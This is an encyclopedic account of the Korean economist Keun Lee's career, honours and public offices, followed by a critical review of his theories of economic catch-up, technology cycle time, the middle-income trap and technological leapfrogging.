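# Keun Lee, economist of catch-up: career, books and public views

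## Training, university posts and public offices

Keun Lee (이근, born 1959) is a South Korean economist who studies economic catch-up, in which a latecomer narrows the gap with the leaders in income, market share or technology. A latecomer is a country or firm that enters an industry after others already lead it. South Korea, once among the poorest countries in the world, is one example. Lee taught at Seoul National University from 1992 until early 2025, then moved to Chung-Ang University, also in Seoul. His book *Schumpeterian Analysis of Economic Catch-up* (2013) won the Schumpeter Prize in 2014, and he has advised the United Nations and a Korean president.

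Schumpeterian economics, named after the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, explains growth by innovation and the replacement of old products, methods and firms. In an interview with Choi and Kim (2021), *Presidential Economic Advisory Body 'National Economic Advisory Council'*, Lee contrasted it with the work of John Maynard Keynes. He said Keynes mainly offered short-term government policy to raise demand, while Schumpeter looked to long-run growth through new technology that creates markets and jobs. Much of Lee's work applies Schumpeter's approach to the middle-income trap, in which a country escapes poverty but its growth stalls before it becomes rich.

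English-language Korean newspapers often spell his name Lee Geun. He shares his Korean name with a scholar of international relations at Seoul National University.

### Education and early posts

Lee received his first degree in economics from Seoul National University in February 1983 and his doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1989. According to Chung-Ang University's *Lee, Keun*, his main adviser was Laura Tyson, who later chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers.

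Sources differ on Lee's master's degree. Chung-Ang's Korean-language page, *이근*, lists one from Seoul National University in 1984. *Keun Lee*, a staff page at HSE University in Moscow, where he has had an affiliation since 2019, lists one from the University of California in 1987. Both may be right, since American doctoral programmes often award a master's on the way, but neither page lists both degrees.

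Biographies of Lee regularly mention three posts outside Korea, mostly without dates. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Appointment of 24 members of the Committee for Development Policy* (2012) lists him as a former consultant at the World Bank, lecturer at the University of Aberdeen in Scotland and research fellow at the East-West Center, a research institute in Hawaii. He probably held the Aberdeen and Hawaii posts between finishing his doctorate and joining the Seoul faculty in August 1992, though it is uncertain which came first. Seoul National University's *학술연구교육상(연구부문)*, a page about a research award, calls the Aberdeen post an assistant professorship, roughly equivalent to a British lectureship.

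Lee's World Bank consultancy seems to have come later, since Kim, in *[Interview] Vice Chairman Lee Geun... 'Futurist Teacher'*, a newspaper profile of April 2021, dates it to 2004–2005. Seoul National University had appointed him assistant professor in 1992, associate professor in 1997 and full professor in 2002. He also taught or held visiting posts at the University of California at Davis, Tsinghua, Hitotsubashi, Hannover and Punjabi universities, according to the Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank.

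### From Chinese state firms to catch-up

His research began with China. *Chinese Firms and the State in Transition* (1991), published two years after his doctorate, used the concepts of property rights and agency problems to analyse the reform of Chinese state enterprises. Property rights determine who controls a firm and who may keep its profits. An agency problem arises when an owner, here the state, depends on managers whose interests differ from its own and whose work it cannot fully observe.

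Anita Chan reviewed the book in *The China Journal* in 1996, together with another on Chinese industrial firms. According to the Wikipedia article *Keun Lee*, she criticised Lee for not exploring how social conditions affected economic efficiency in China. This is a reasonable objection to the book's scope. Chinese state firms also housed their workers and looked after their welfare, for instance, which an analysis that starts from ownership and managers' incentives can easily overlook.

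A second book, *New East Asian Economic Development* (1993), examined how capitalism and socialism interact. Over the following fifteen years, Lee moved from comparing economic systems to asking how latecomers grow. According to Seoul National University's award page, this work became a research subject of his own, the "economics of catch-up", which he studied at the level of the firm, the industry and the country. The page also describes him as one of the main members of an international research group on catch-up, along with Richard Nelson of Columbia University, one of the founders of modern evolutionary economics. Lee also continued to study China, publishing with two co-authors in 2006 on companies run by Chinese universities and with a different co-author in 2008 on the origins of Chinese business groups.

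### The Center for Economic Catch-up and *Research Policy*

Lee set up a research body called the Center for Economic Catch-up. His fellow's page at CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, lists him as its founding director (*Keun Lee*), and Kim dates his directorship from 2008, so the center was very likely founded that year. More recent biographies list him as its chairman.

The Center appears to be separate from Seoul National University. A conference page, *Our Speakers*, gives its name as "Center for Economic Catch-up, Inc". The International Schumpeter Society, which awards the Schumpeter Prize, listed the local sponsors of its 2018 conference with the university's initials after the university's own institutes but not after the Center. The Center is easy to confuse with the Center for Comparative Economic Studies, which Lee also headed and which did belong to the university, according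 to the University of Johannesburg's *Prof Keun Lee*.

The Center's regular publication for general readers is a yearly Korean-language economic outlook, 한국경제 대전망. Thirty-five economists contributed to the 2026 edition, according to the bookseller Librairie Coréenne's page *2026 Korean Economic Outlook*. Its chapters cover AI, geopolitics, the main economic variables, Korean industries, and interest rates and asset markets. The epilogue discusses an Economic Catch-up Index, which compares countries' progress towards the leaders. The edition concluded that Korean income per head had stalled, that China was gaining on the United States much more slowly than before, and that India had overtaken Japan.

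By June 2012 Lee was also an editor of *Research Policy*, a leading journal in the study of innovation. Editors choose the referees and decide which papers to publish, so the post gave him some influence over a field in which he was a prominent author. In 2001 the journal had published his article with Chaisung Lim on technological catch-up in Korean industries. He has also been associate editor of *Industrial and Corporate Change*, another main outlet for Schumpeterian work, and managing editor of the *Seoul Journal of Economics*.

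### The UN Committee for Development Policy

The Committee for Development Policy is a group of 24 experts who advise the UN Economic and Social Council on development and international cooperation, mostly on medium- and long-term questions. Every three years it reviews the list of least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest and most vulnerable economies. The secretary-general nominates the members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity.

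Lee was a member of the UN Committee for Development Policy from 2013 to 2018. Copenhagen Business School, where he was later a visiting professor, gives these dates, while CIFAR gives 2014–18. The Council appointed him on 27 July 2012 for a term from 1 January 2013 to the end of 2015, in the decision *Elections, nominations, confirmations and appointments to subsidiary and related bodies* (2012). The secretary-general nominated him again in January 2015, and the committee's *CDP Membership 1966* (2025) lists him for both 2013–15 and 2016–18.

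For the committee's 2013 session, the first of his term, Lee and John Mathews wrote a background paper on how science, technology and innovation could speed up the move to sustainable development. The UN Committee for Development Policy (2013) listed the same subject among the themes of that session's report.

### The Schumpeter Prize and other honours

Wolfgang Stolper and Horst Hanusch started the International Joseph A. Schumpeter Society in 1986 to promote research in Schumpeter's spirit. The non-profit society is based in Augsburg, Germany, and the University of Gothenburg's *Schumpeter Society and Schumpeter Prize* gives its membership as 379 people from 56 countries. The society sets a theme for each round of its prize, and the 2014 theme was the foundations of economic change. The International Schumpeter Society's *Schumpeter prize* lists two winners for that year, Lee and the British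 economist Geoffrey Hodgson, whose *Conceptualizing Capitalism* had not yet been published. HSE University describes Lee as the first winner from a university outside the West.

He was the society's president-elect by January 2015 and its president from 2016 to 2018. He brought the society's 2018 conference, the main event of his term, to Seoul National University and chaired the local organising committee.

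Most of Lee's honours before 2019 were Korean. The European Association for Evolutionary Political Economy gave him its Kapp Prize in 2019. He received the fellow award of the Eurasia Business and Economics Society (EBES) in Istanbul on 6 July 2023 and spoke on Schumpeterian economics and catch-up by latecomers, according to the Global Labor Organization's *EBES 44 Istanbul, July 6-8, 2023. Conference Report* (2023).

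| Year | Honour | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Maekyung Economist Award, for the best economics article of the year | *Maeil Business Newspaper* |
| 2004 | Chung-ram Prize, for an economist aged 45 or under | Korean Economic Association |
| 2008 | Research award | Seoul National University |
| 2009 | Chung Foundation Award, for the best book of the year | *Maeil Business Newspaper* |
| 2011 | Lifetime fellowship | Korea Academy of Science and Technology |
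| 2014 | Schumpeter Prize, with Geoffrey Hodgson | International Schumpeter Society |
| 2015 | Academic Prize | National Academy of Sciences of Korea |
| 2017 | Award for research on the Korean economy | Korean Economic Association |
| 2019 | Kapp Prize | European Association for Evolutionary Political Economy |
| 2023 | Fellow award | Eurasia Business and Economics Society |
| 2024 | Best paper award, with D. K. Kim | *Review of Evolutionary Political Economy* |

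### Vice-chairman of the National Economic Advisory Council

Lee's highest public office was in South Korea, where Article 93 of the constitution provides for a National Economic Advisory Council to advise the president on economic policy. Under the rules in the council's *Organization*, the members besides the president are a vice-chair, up to five senior officials including the finance minister, up to thirty outside experts, and heads of agencies or research institutes whom the president picks for particular topics. The president chairs the council, so the vice-chair is its working head.

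Lee was already a member in 2019, when he and several other experts published *Digital Society 2.0*, a book on extending digital technology to education, health and the labour market. President Moon Jae-in made him vice-chairman in January 2021. Choi and Kim write that the choice surprised many economists because Lee was a moderate and Moon's government was left-wing. He had left by 1 September 2022, when Moon's successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, appointed the economist Lee In-ho to the post.

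Choi and Kim interviewed him on 1 April 2021, three months into the job, so their article covers his proposals but contains little evidence of their results. He had told a full meeting of the council that Korean capitalism should move from the Anglo-American model towards the Nordic one. Two of his proposals for doing this concerned shareholders' votes. Founders of young companies could keep shares with extra votes when the company went public, and investors would gain votes the longer they held their shares. Both changes would strengthen owners who care about a company's long-term value against those who want a quick return.

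Lee discussed a change in innovation policy with Moon. Earlier governments had developed technology and passed it on to companies, but private firms had since become able to develop their own. Lee wanted the state instead to buy new products from firms that had good technology but no early buyers.

He openly criticised the government's welfare policy. He said Korea had escaped the middle-income trap but was close to a "welfare state trap", with income per head stuck at about 70% of the American level after adjusting for prices. He thought too much of the new welfare spending was in cash, and preferred childcare, nursing and education services, which create jobs and make it easier for women to take other jobs. In 2019, 60.0% of Korean women were in the labour force, against 81.1% in Sweden.

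The post also involved diplomacy. Lee represented Korea on the panel of experts that prepared the economic agenda for the G7 summit of June 2021, to which Britain had invited South Korea, Australia, India and South Africa. He described the aim as transparent trade rules that would protect smaller countries from arbitrary action by either the United States or China. He also told the newspaper that *Digital Society 2.0*, of which he was an author, had laid the ground for Moon's Digital New Deal, a government programme of digital investment.

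### Chung-Ang University and the Korean Economic Association

Lee left Seoul National University in February 2025, keeping the title of professor emeritus, and became a distinguished professor at Chung-Ang University, where he teaches a graduate course on economic development. He was president of the Korean Economic Association by March 2025 and still held the office in late December.

The association publishes research, runs conferences and polls its members on policy. The theme of its 2025 international conference was slow growth and rising inequality, and Lee discussed both problems in an interview with Kim and Kim (2026), *Lee Geun, President of the Korean Economic Association*. In a May 2025 survey of members, 80.5% of the 200 respondents wanted the new government to put more weight on growth than on distribution. Lee instead held that the content of growth matters more than the rate,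 since Korean growth had been making distribution worse. He called for a move from low taxes and low welfare to a medium level of both, and pointed out that Korea's tax revenue was 18.6% of national income, against an OECD average of 25.4% in 2023. About 80% of economists in an association survey shared his support for a tax on income from financial investments, which the political parties had agreed on and then dropped.

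## Why some countries escape the middle-income trap

In *Schumpeterian Analysis of Economic Catch-up*, Lee argued that South Korea and Taiwan escaped the middle-income trap by moving, from the mid-1980s, into technologies where knowledge quickly goes out of date. Latecomers have less old knowledge to master in such fields, so they can compete sooner. Lee supports this with patent data on firms, industries and countries. Shin (2014), in *Reflections on Catch-up*, reviewed the prize-winning book together with Deepak Nayyar's history of developing countries in the world economy. Soumonni (2014) reviewed it for the *African Journal of Science, Technology, Innovation and Development*.

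### The argument

In Lee's account, a poor country can sell clothing or assembled goods abroad because its labour is cheap. As it grows, wages rise and poorer countries undercut it, but its firms do not yet have the technology to compete with those of rich countries. Lee thought countries were most likely to get stuck at about 20–30% of American income per head. Brazil reached 32% in 1980 but had fallen to 22.7% by 2009. Malaysia grew quickly until the mid-1990s, then rose only from 25.7% in 1995 to 27.5% in 2009. Korea was well behind Brazil in 1980, at 21%, but had reached 61% by 2009.

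Investment in factories and machines no longer closes such a gap by itself. In the book's second chapter, *Knowledge as a key factor for economic catch-up*, Lee agreed with other Schumpeterian economists that catch-up depended mainly on capital in the 1960s and 1970s, and on technological capability in the 1980s and 1990s. Yet among middle-income countries, the share of national income spent on research and development (R&D) hardly rises with income, as Lee (2013) pointed out in *Capability Failure and Industrial Policy to Move beyond the Middle-Income Trap*.

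Economists usually justify research subsidies as a remedy for market failure, in which firms capable of research do too little of it because others can copy the results. Lee replied that many firms in developing countries do no research because they have never had the chance to learn how, a problem he called capability failure. A tax break does little for a firm without a laboratory, so he preferred joint projects with public research institutes, in which firms learn by taking part.

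Firms that are ready to do research still have to choose a field. Lee imagined Korea or Taiwan in the mid-1980s choosing between medicines and semiconductors, both more valuable than the clothing and calculators they had exported in the 1970s. A new drug company depends heavily on old knowledge, which the leaders have. Knowledge about semiconductors loses its value faster, so an entrant needs less of it, runs into fewer of the leaders' patents and pays less in royalties. New technologies also appear more often in semiconductors, and a latecomer may be among the first to use one. Lee concluded that semiconductors were the better choice, though he admitted he was judging with hindsight.

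Lee saw fast-changing fields as a stage in a country's development. Once its firms are strong enough, the country can enter the slower-changing fields where rich countries specialise and high barriers keep out newer rivals.

Lee also thought that poorer countries gain when others escape the trap. If every developing country exports the same cheap goods, the prices of those goods fall, which economists call the adding-up problem. Korea and Taiwan took over markets that Japan had left, and poorer Asian countries later took over markets from Korea and Taiwan.

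### Technology cycle time

A patent cites earlier patents on related inventions, and Lee used these citations to measure how fast knowledge ages. The technology cycle time of a patent is its mean citation lag, the average number of years between its own application and the applications for the patents it cites. For a patent filed in year t that cites n patents filed in years t₁ to tₙ:

cycle time = [(t − t₁) + (t − t₂) + … + (t − tₙ)] / n

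A patent from 2000 that cites patents from 1990, 1995 and 1998 has lags of 10, 5 and 2 years. Its cycle time is the average of these lags, about 5.7 years. A field's cycle time is the average over all its patents. The average over a country's patents indicates whether its inventors work mostly in fields with short or long cycle times, although it also falls if they cite newer patents than others in the same field do.

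Short cycle time is different from high technology. Pharmaceuticals, for example, are high technology but have a long cycle. Lee also counted clothing, textiles, sugar, radios and refrigerators among the long-cycle industries that Korea gradually relied on less.

A short cycle time is also different from high growth. The formula doesn't include sales or the number of new patents, and knowledge can become outdated quickly in a field whose market is shrinking. Lee's claim that short-cycle fields offer more openings therefore needs separate evidence. In the book's ninth chapter, *Hypothesizing a theory of technological turning points*, he compared cycle time with technological opportunity, meaning how readily research in a field leads to new inventions. He reported that cycle time was a much better explanatory variable.

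### Evidence from firms, industries and countries

Lee first compared Korean and American firms. The Korean firms specialised more in short-cycle technologies, and this specialisation was associated with higher profits. He then compared technological fields and found that latecomers caught up in those with shorter cycles, while advanced countries held larger shares of those with longer cycles.

Lee found that until the mid-1980s, the cycle times of Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore were similar to or longer than those of rich countries and other middle-income countries. They then became much shorter. In his panel analysis, which followed a set of countries over time, shorter cycles went with faster growth in the four Asian economies, but longer cycles went with faster growth in the rich countries and the other middle-income countries.

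Among the other middle-income countries, which still need a way out of the trap, growth was associated with slow technologies. This fits poorly with Lee's advice to move into fast fields. Lee could answer that these countries never grew enough to escape, so their pattern is a poor model. Even so, the result does not directly support giving that advice to Brazil or Malaysia.

This research uses several patent measures besides cycle time. Self-citation is the share of a firm's citations that go to its own earlier patents, and indicates how far the firm builds on its own knowledge. Localisation is the equivalent for a country, based on citations to patents from the same country. Diversification measures how many technological fields a country's patents cover, and originality measures how wide a range of fields they draw on. Decentralisation is low when a few large firms hold most of the patents.

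Lee and colleagues applied all of these except self-citation to the US patents of 32 economies, then grouped economies with similar scores. Lee drew on this work in *National Innovation Systems and Alternative Pathways for Latecomers*, a chapter of his 2024 book. The table gives 2008–2015 averages for four of the groups. A relative cycle time below 1 means that knowledge ages faster than average.

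| Economies | Relative cycle time | Localisation | Diversification | Patents a year | Growth of income per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, UK | 1.111 | 0.091 | 0.698 | 4,725 | 0.04% |
| China, South Korea, Taiwan | 0.842 | 0.104 | 0.655 | 8,426 | 4.39% |
| Hong Kong, Ireland, Singapore, Spain | 1.002 | 0.037 | 0.285 | 533 | 1.52% |
| Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Malaysia, Mexico, South Africa, Thailand | 1.175 | 0.029 | 0.089 | 67 | 1.51% |

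China, Korea and Taiwan had by far the shortest cycles and the fastest growth. But cycle time alone does not distinguish rich countries from trapped ones, because the European countries and Canada had long cycles, as did the seven countries Lee regards as trapped. Diversification distinguishes the two groups much better. The figures for the trapped countries are also based on very few patents, an average of 67 a year.

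The trapped countries grew at almost the same rate in these years as Hong Kong, Ireland, Singapore and Spain, which had already escaped. The period includes the financial crisis, which hit Ireland and Spain hard, so it is a poor guide to long-run growth.

A firm-level study, *Patterns of Catch-up in Technologies and Markets*, fits Lee's account better. It used self-citation and other citation measures to compare latecomers with incumbents. Latecomers tended to catch up in technology before the market, and they used different technologies from the incumbents. Whether they could succeed by relying on more recent technology depended on the length of the sector's technology cycle.

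### Institutions and levels of income

Lee's emphasis on technology put him at odds with economists who explain growth mainly by institutions, such as secure property rights and the rule of law. He and Byung-Yeon Kim had examined that view in a 2009 panel study of countries at different income levels. According to Lee's later summary, political institutions and secondary education seemed to matter for growth in lower-income countries, while technological development and higher education mattered more in upper-middle-income and high-income countries.

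Lee took this to mean that weak technology is the main obstacle for middle-income countries as a group. Dani Rodrik, a development economist, had instead recommended looking for the main obstacle in each country separately. A government that follows Rodrik may find that its problem is credit or electricity, while one that follows Lee would focus on research and universities.

The study supports the claim that differences in institutions explain little of why some upper-middle-income countries outgrow others, but it does not show that institutions stop mattering as countries grow richer. Lee's own explanation for the result was that upper-middle-income and rich countries have similarly good institutions. A statistical analysis will find little effect from a factor that hardly varies within a group, however important that factor may be.

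### Does specialisation cause growth?

Korea may have grown because its firms had become capable, and their move into short-cycle fields may have been a result of that capability. Lee's history of Korean firms offers some support for this. In the 1970s they bought foreign know-how and training before doing their own research. LG Electronics, for example, licensed know-how in 1969, first reported R&D spending for 1976 and applied for patents in 1978.

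Lee (2009), in *How Can Korea be a Role Model for Catch-up Development*, identified the mid-1980s as the turning point, when Korea began to emphasise research inside private firms. Korea's technology cycle times also began to shorten at about that time. Because research and specialisation changed together, the link between short cycles and growth is not enough to tell which of them caused the growth.

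Lee's claim, however, applies only to countries whose firms can already do research. He recommended fast fields to these countries and thought they would do better there than in slow ones. A good test would compare countries with equally capable firms that chose different fields. Comparing Korea and Taiwan would not provide this test, because they made much the same choice at about the same time.

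Lee considered whether a single variable could explain such a complicated process. In his chapter on turning points, he answered that cycle time reflects many other changes, and he related it to diversification and localisation. This makes cycle time a useful summary of how a country's technology is developing, but it also makes it harder to say that cycle time is itself the cause.

Richard Nelson, a fellow member of Lee's research group on catch-up, described the mechanism somewhat differently in his endorsement of Lee's 2013 book. He stressed that in several of the industries where Korea and Taiwan succeeded, the new technology required different skills from the old one, so the established leaders lost part of their advantage. If Nelson is right, the speed of technological change matters less than whether it requires new skills. A short cycle time is little help to an outsider if each new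 product still builds on what the leaders know best.

Rapid technological change can also shut latecomers out. Leaders may move on to the next generation of a product when a latecomer has nearly mastered the current one, cutting its learning short. Lee acknowledged this in *Economics of Technology Cycle Time (TCT) and Catch-up by Latecomers* (2024), a review article in the *Journal of Evolutionary Economics*. He wrote that short cycle times lower the barriers to entry, but that only latecomers with enough absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use outside knowledge, can benefit.

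This qualification is sensible and agrees with what Korean firms did in the 1970s, but it makes the theory harder to test. Unless economists measure a country's absorptive capacity beforehand, they can attribute any failure in a fast-changing field to not having enough of it.

### How far the Korean and Taiwanese cases apply elsewhere

Korea and Taiwan are fairly small economies that grew by exporting, and few countries have followed their path. A World Bank study found that only 13 of 101 middle-income economies became high-income between 1960 and 2008. Of these, only Korea and Taiwan belong to the short-cycle group in Lee's 2024 chapter. The others include Greece, Israel, Mauritius and oil-exporting Equatorial Guinea. In Lee's favour, Korea and Taiwan started further behind than most of the others. Ten of the other eleven were already upper-middle-income economies in 1960, with 20–40% of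 American income per head.

China has since become a third and much larger case for Lee's theory, while Hong Kong and Singapore have become weaker ones. In 2013 he counted them among the four Asian economies whose cycle times had shortened, but in 2008–2015 their group's average was almost exactly 1. This may be partly because they had already moved on to fields with longer cycle times, as his theory predicts successful latecomers will. The average for Korea, Taiwan and China was still 0.842, so they had not yet moved far in that direction.

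In 2013 Lee asked whether every successful latecomer must go through a short-cycle phase, and by 2024 he had concluded that they need not. He described a second, "balanced" path, on which Ireland, Spain, Hong Kong and Singapore caught up without specialising heavily in either short-cycle or long-cycle fields. He put India on this path too, because it is strong both in information technology, which has short cycles, and in pharmaceuticals. He also discussed growth based on natural resources, with Chile and Malaysia as examples. These additions make the theory more believable but less useful as a guide for governments, which now have to choose between several paths. The short-cycle path still has the fastest growth on record.

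### How firms, industries and countries interact

Lee linked short cycles to a different measure of success at each of his three levels of study: profits for firms, technological catch-up for industries and growth of national income for countries. Profitable firms may not make a country rich if they are few or buy most of their parts and machinery abroad. In *Toward a knowledge-based theory of economic catch-up*, the chapter that brings his findings together, Lee pointed to a degree of consistency across the three levels, but similar patterns do not explain how one level affects another.

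His 2024 book comes closer to an answer. In its *Introduction*, Lee explained economic performance as the outcome of interactions between firms, industries, regions and countries. In China after its market reforms, for example, privately owned local firms began with lower productivity than foreign-owned ones. As the country's institutions improved, the private firms made better use of them and eventually caught up. The example shows a country-level change working through a particular kind of firm, but it concerns institutions and ownership rather than cycle time.

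### Is there a trap, and how should it be measured?

Some economists doubt that the middle-income trap exists. Kanchoochat, in *The Middle-Income Trap and East Asian Miracle Lessons*, found no consensus on the matter, partly because researchers use the same term but study different cases with different methods. Jong-Wha Lee (2020), in *Convergence Success and the Middle-Income Trap*, studied middle-income economies from 1960 to 2014. He rejected the trap hypothesis because he found no clear pattern of more frequent slowdowns at upper-middle incomes.

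Keun Lee's argument can still hold despite this finding. It requires only that many countries stop gaining on the United States and that technology helps explain which ones do. *Middle-income country trap and total factor productivity growth* (2024), by Young Hoon Lee and Jungsoo Park, supports the second claim. It found that countries that had escaped differed from those that had not mainly in the growth of total factor productivity, which is output growth that additional labour, capital and other inputs do not account for. This growth can come from better technology, but also from better management or moving workers out of farming, so the study supports Keun Lee's theory only indirectly.

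The number of escapes also depends on the definition of a rich country. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2024*, 34 middle-income economies had reached high-income status since the 1990s, although together they have fewer than 250 million people. Lee disputed this picture in a December 2024 commentary, *Keun Lee urges the World Bank to adopt a more reliable measure*. He calculated that the high-income threshold had fallen from 30% of American income per head in 1990 to 24% in 2012 and about 20% in 2024. The Bank raises the threshold in line with prices, so it falls as a share of American income whenever that income grows faster than prices.

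Lee also complained that the Bank converts incomes at market exchange rates. He wanted it to use purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in the cost of living. By that measure, Malaysia had 45.5% of American income per head in 2023 and Chile had 36%, yet the Bank classes Malaysia as middle-income and Chile as high-income. Mexico had fallen from 35% in the early 2010s to 30%, and Brazil, at just under 25%, was about where it had been in 2000. Korea had reached 73%, ahead of Japan at 63%.

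Lee's preferred measure makes several Latin American countries look less successful, but it makes some other countries look more successful. Turkey, still middle-income by the Bank's definition, was at 51%, and both Turkey and Malaysia were above the 20–40% range that Lee associates with the trap. Malaysia is a particular difficulty for him because he placed it in the trapped group in his 2024 chapter, based on its patents. He noted there that it had recently shown signs of escaping, and suggested that its natural resources may have provided another way out.

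## Leapfrogging, windows of opportunity and detours

Lee's 2013 book explained why latecomers find some technologies easier to enter than others. In an earlier paper with Chaisung Lim, he had examined how latecomers go on to overtake the leaders. *Technological regimes, catching-up and leapfrogging* (2001) compared six Korean industries and found that firms had caught up by following the leaders' path, skipping part of it, or creating a new one. Lee and Lim counted the last two as leapfrogging.

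The idea of leapfrogging came from Carlota Perez and Luc Soete, who argued in 1988 that latecomers have a chance to catch up when a new technology appears, because everyone is then a beginner and the leaders still have money invested in the old technology.

### Three patterns of catch-up

Latecomers that follow the leaders' path go through the same stages of technology, only faster. Lee and Lim found this pattern in Korean consumer electronics, personal computers and machine tools. Korean makers of cars and memory chips stayed on the leaders' path but skipped some stages. Korea's mobile-phone industry created a new path by adopting a technology that the leaders were not yet using.

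Samsung's first memory chips are an example of skipping a stage. The Korean government wanted companies to begin with chips that held 1 kilobit of data, according to Lee (2005), in *Making a Technological Catch-up*. Samsung instead started with 64-kilobit chips in the early 1980s, without government help, as the world industry was moving up from 16 kilobits.

*Economics of Technological Leapfrogging* (Lee 2019) explained the choice by comparing generations of technology. Old equipment is cheap and easy to buy, but firms that use it can compete only at the bottom of the market. Current equipment makes a latecomer as productive as the leaders, and its lower wages may then put it ahead, so the leaders are often unwilling to sell that equipment. A new technology is usually expensive and unreliable at first, though it may eventually be much better.

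A new technology's low productivity at first gives latecomers a chance to catch up. Suppose the leader's factory makes 100 units a day, the latecomer's old one makes 50, and a factory with the new technology would make 70. The latecomer would gain 20 units a day by switching at once, while the leader would lose 30. The leader therefore has good reason to wait, but by the time the new technology can make more than 100 units a day, the latecomer has years of experience with it.

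Lee and Lim disagreed with Perez and Soete about where latecomers get their knowledge. Korean firms entered new fields by working with foreign companies rather than generating the knowledge themselves. The important research projects combined public and private work, except in the car industry, where the research was all private.

### The choice of CDMA

Lee's main example of a new path is Korea's choice of a mobile-phone standard. When Korea was considering entering the industry, the American firm Motorola was the leader and most American phones were analogue. The main European standard was GSM, a digital system that gives each caller short slots of time on a shared frequency. The Korean communications ministry preferred CDMA, in which many callers use the same frequency at once and codes separate their signals. CDMA was expected to fit more calls into the available frequencies, with better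 sound and security, but nobody had yet built a commercial network with it.

Lee identified two risks in such a decision. A country may choose a technology that loses to a rival, or it may choose well and still find no early customers. The telephone operator, Samsung and LG all had strong reservations about CDMA. The ministry went ahead because it thought Korea would never catch up by adopting standards others had already established.

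The state took on much of the risk. It made CDMA a national research project in 1989, and a 1991 contract brought in Qualcomm, the American company with the core technology. A state laboratory, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, followed foreign research and set technical targets. Samsung and other manufacturers helped turn Qualcomm's technology into working products. In 1993 the ministry declared CDMA the national standard, which gave those products a home market.

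Korea's choice of CDMA over GSM helped Samsung enter the industry and grow, but did not make it the world leader. Nokia of Finland overtook Motorola in 1998 with GSM phones, and Samsung overtook Nokia only in 2012, with smartphones that ran Google's Android. Korea's success with CDMA also does not show that it would have done worse with GSM.

Korea spread its risk more widely in high-definition television. Japanese companies had developed an analogue system and promoted it in Korea during the 1988 Olympics. After an American firm demonstrated digital television in 1990, a Korean group of companies, universities and state laboratories chose digital instead. The United States had not yet settled on a digital standard, so the group assigned different companies to work on different candidate standards. Lee, Lim and Song (2005), in *Emerging Digital Technology as a Window of Opportunity and Technological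 Leapfrogging*, found that watching the standard-setting process closely reduced the risk of a wrong choice. LG also bought a stake in Zenith, an American company with important patents, and eventually acquired all of it.

### The catch-up cycle

An older theory, the product life cycle, held that factories move to poorer countries as a product matures, while leadership of the industry stays in rich ones. Lee and Malerba (2017), in *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership*, set out to explain why leadership moves too, often more than once. They divided a latecomer's rise and fall into four stages:

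- **Entry:** its firms start production, usually with the help of low wages or a cheap currency.
- **Gradual catch-up:** they gain market share as they learn, mostly with cheaper products.
- **Forging ahead:** they take the lead by making good use of a window of opportunity.
- **Falling behind:** a newer latecomer overtakes them in turn.

A window of opportunity is a change that gives latecomers a chance to overtake the leaders. Lee and Malerba distinguished three kinds. A technology window opens with a major innovation. A demand window opens when new customers appear, tastes change or a recession makes equipment cheap. A policy window opens when a government changes the rules or supports local firms, for example by restricting foreign competitors.

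The steel industry had windows of all three kinds. American firms dominated it in the first half of the twentieth century. Japanese firms then adopted and improved the basic oxygen furnace, an Austrian invention, while American firms kept their existing methods. The Japanese government helped by negotiating a collective licence at a much lower royalty. Lee and Ki (2017), in *Rise of latecomers and catch-up cycles in the world steel industry*, dated Japan's lead to 1980.

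The Korean steelmaker POSCO began with mature Japanese technology. In the 1970s it could have been an early user of continuous casting, then a new method, but it did not yet have the skills. Its chance came in the recession after the second oil shock, when established firms were more willing to sell modern technology cheaply. POSCO used this technology to equip a second mill. The government was also planning to expand shipbuilding and car-making, which both used a lot of steel. POSCO overtook Japan's Nippon Steel in output in 1998.

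Lee and Malerba drew on studies of six industries:

| Industry | Changes in leadership | Main windows |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | Motorola to Nokia, 1998; Nokia to Samsung, 2012 | Digital phones, then smartphones |
| Memory chips | US to Japan, 1982; Japan to South Korea, 1993 | New chip generations; recessions |
| Cameras | Germany to Japan, mid-1960s | Single-lens reflex camera |
| Regional jets | European makers to Bombardier of Canada, 1995; Bombardier to Embraer of Brazil, 2005 | Demand for smaller, then larger jets |
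| Steel | US to Japan, 1980; Japan to South Korea, 1998 | New furnace and state-arranged licence; then recession |
| Wine | New World producers join France and Italy, mid-1990s; Old World recovers, mid-2000s | New consumers, then changing tastes and EU reform |

Lee and Malerba concluded that using windows opened by new technology is critical to taking the lead in an industry. Phones, cameras and the first change of leadership in steel support this, but radical new technology did not help open the windows in wine, and demand was the main factor in regional jets. Lee and Malerba replied that changes in demand and policy work largely by encouraging firms to innovate or adopt new technology. That is plausible, but it makes their conclusion hard to disprove, since almost any successful response to a new market involves some innovation.

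Leaders sometimes keep their position, as Japanese camera makers did when photography became digital. Korean firms have led in memory chips since 1993. Some latecomers, such as Ireland's software industry, never take the lead. These cases make the theory more realistic, but each of the six industries had at least one major shift in leadership or market share, so the sample can't show how often windows of opportunity open without one.

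### Why leaders respond slowly

A leader's skills, equipment and customers are tied to the existing technology. Motorola kept investing heavily in analogue phones after digital standards had begun to spread, because it believed customers would accept the direction it set. Lee and Malerba called this kind of behaviour an incumbent trap.

Institutions can also hold leaders back. Universities may teach the old technology, and banks may prefer to finance it. In 1994, the Japanese government tried to move its television industry to digital, but companies that had invested in the analogue system resisted. In wine, European Union subsidies and regulations tied producers to their existing products until the reforms of the late 2000s.

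Lee and Malerba acknowledged that a leader's decision to wait may be reasonable at the time and look like a trap only in hindsight. Many new technologies never improve enough to replace the old ones, and a leader that adopted them all would waste a lot of money.

### Barriers and detours

Lee's books applied these ideas to whole economies. *Economic Catch-up and Technological Leapfrogging* (2016) deals with South Korea and combines macroeconomics with studies of industries and firms. On the publisher's page for the book, the innovation scholar Bengt-Åke Lundvall wrote that Lee attributes Korea's success to dominant firms entering technologies that were new and changing rapidly.

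In *The Art of Economic Catch-up* (2019), Lee asked what a country must do before it can leapfrog. He started from the paradox that a country cannot catch up if it only keeps imitating. ACAES's *Review of Keun Lee, The Art of Economic Catch-Up* called the book "a real eye opener".

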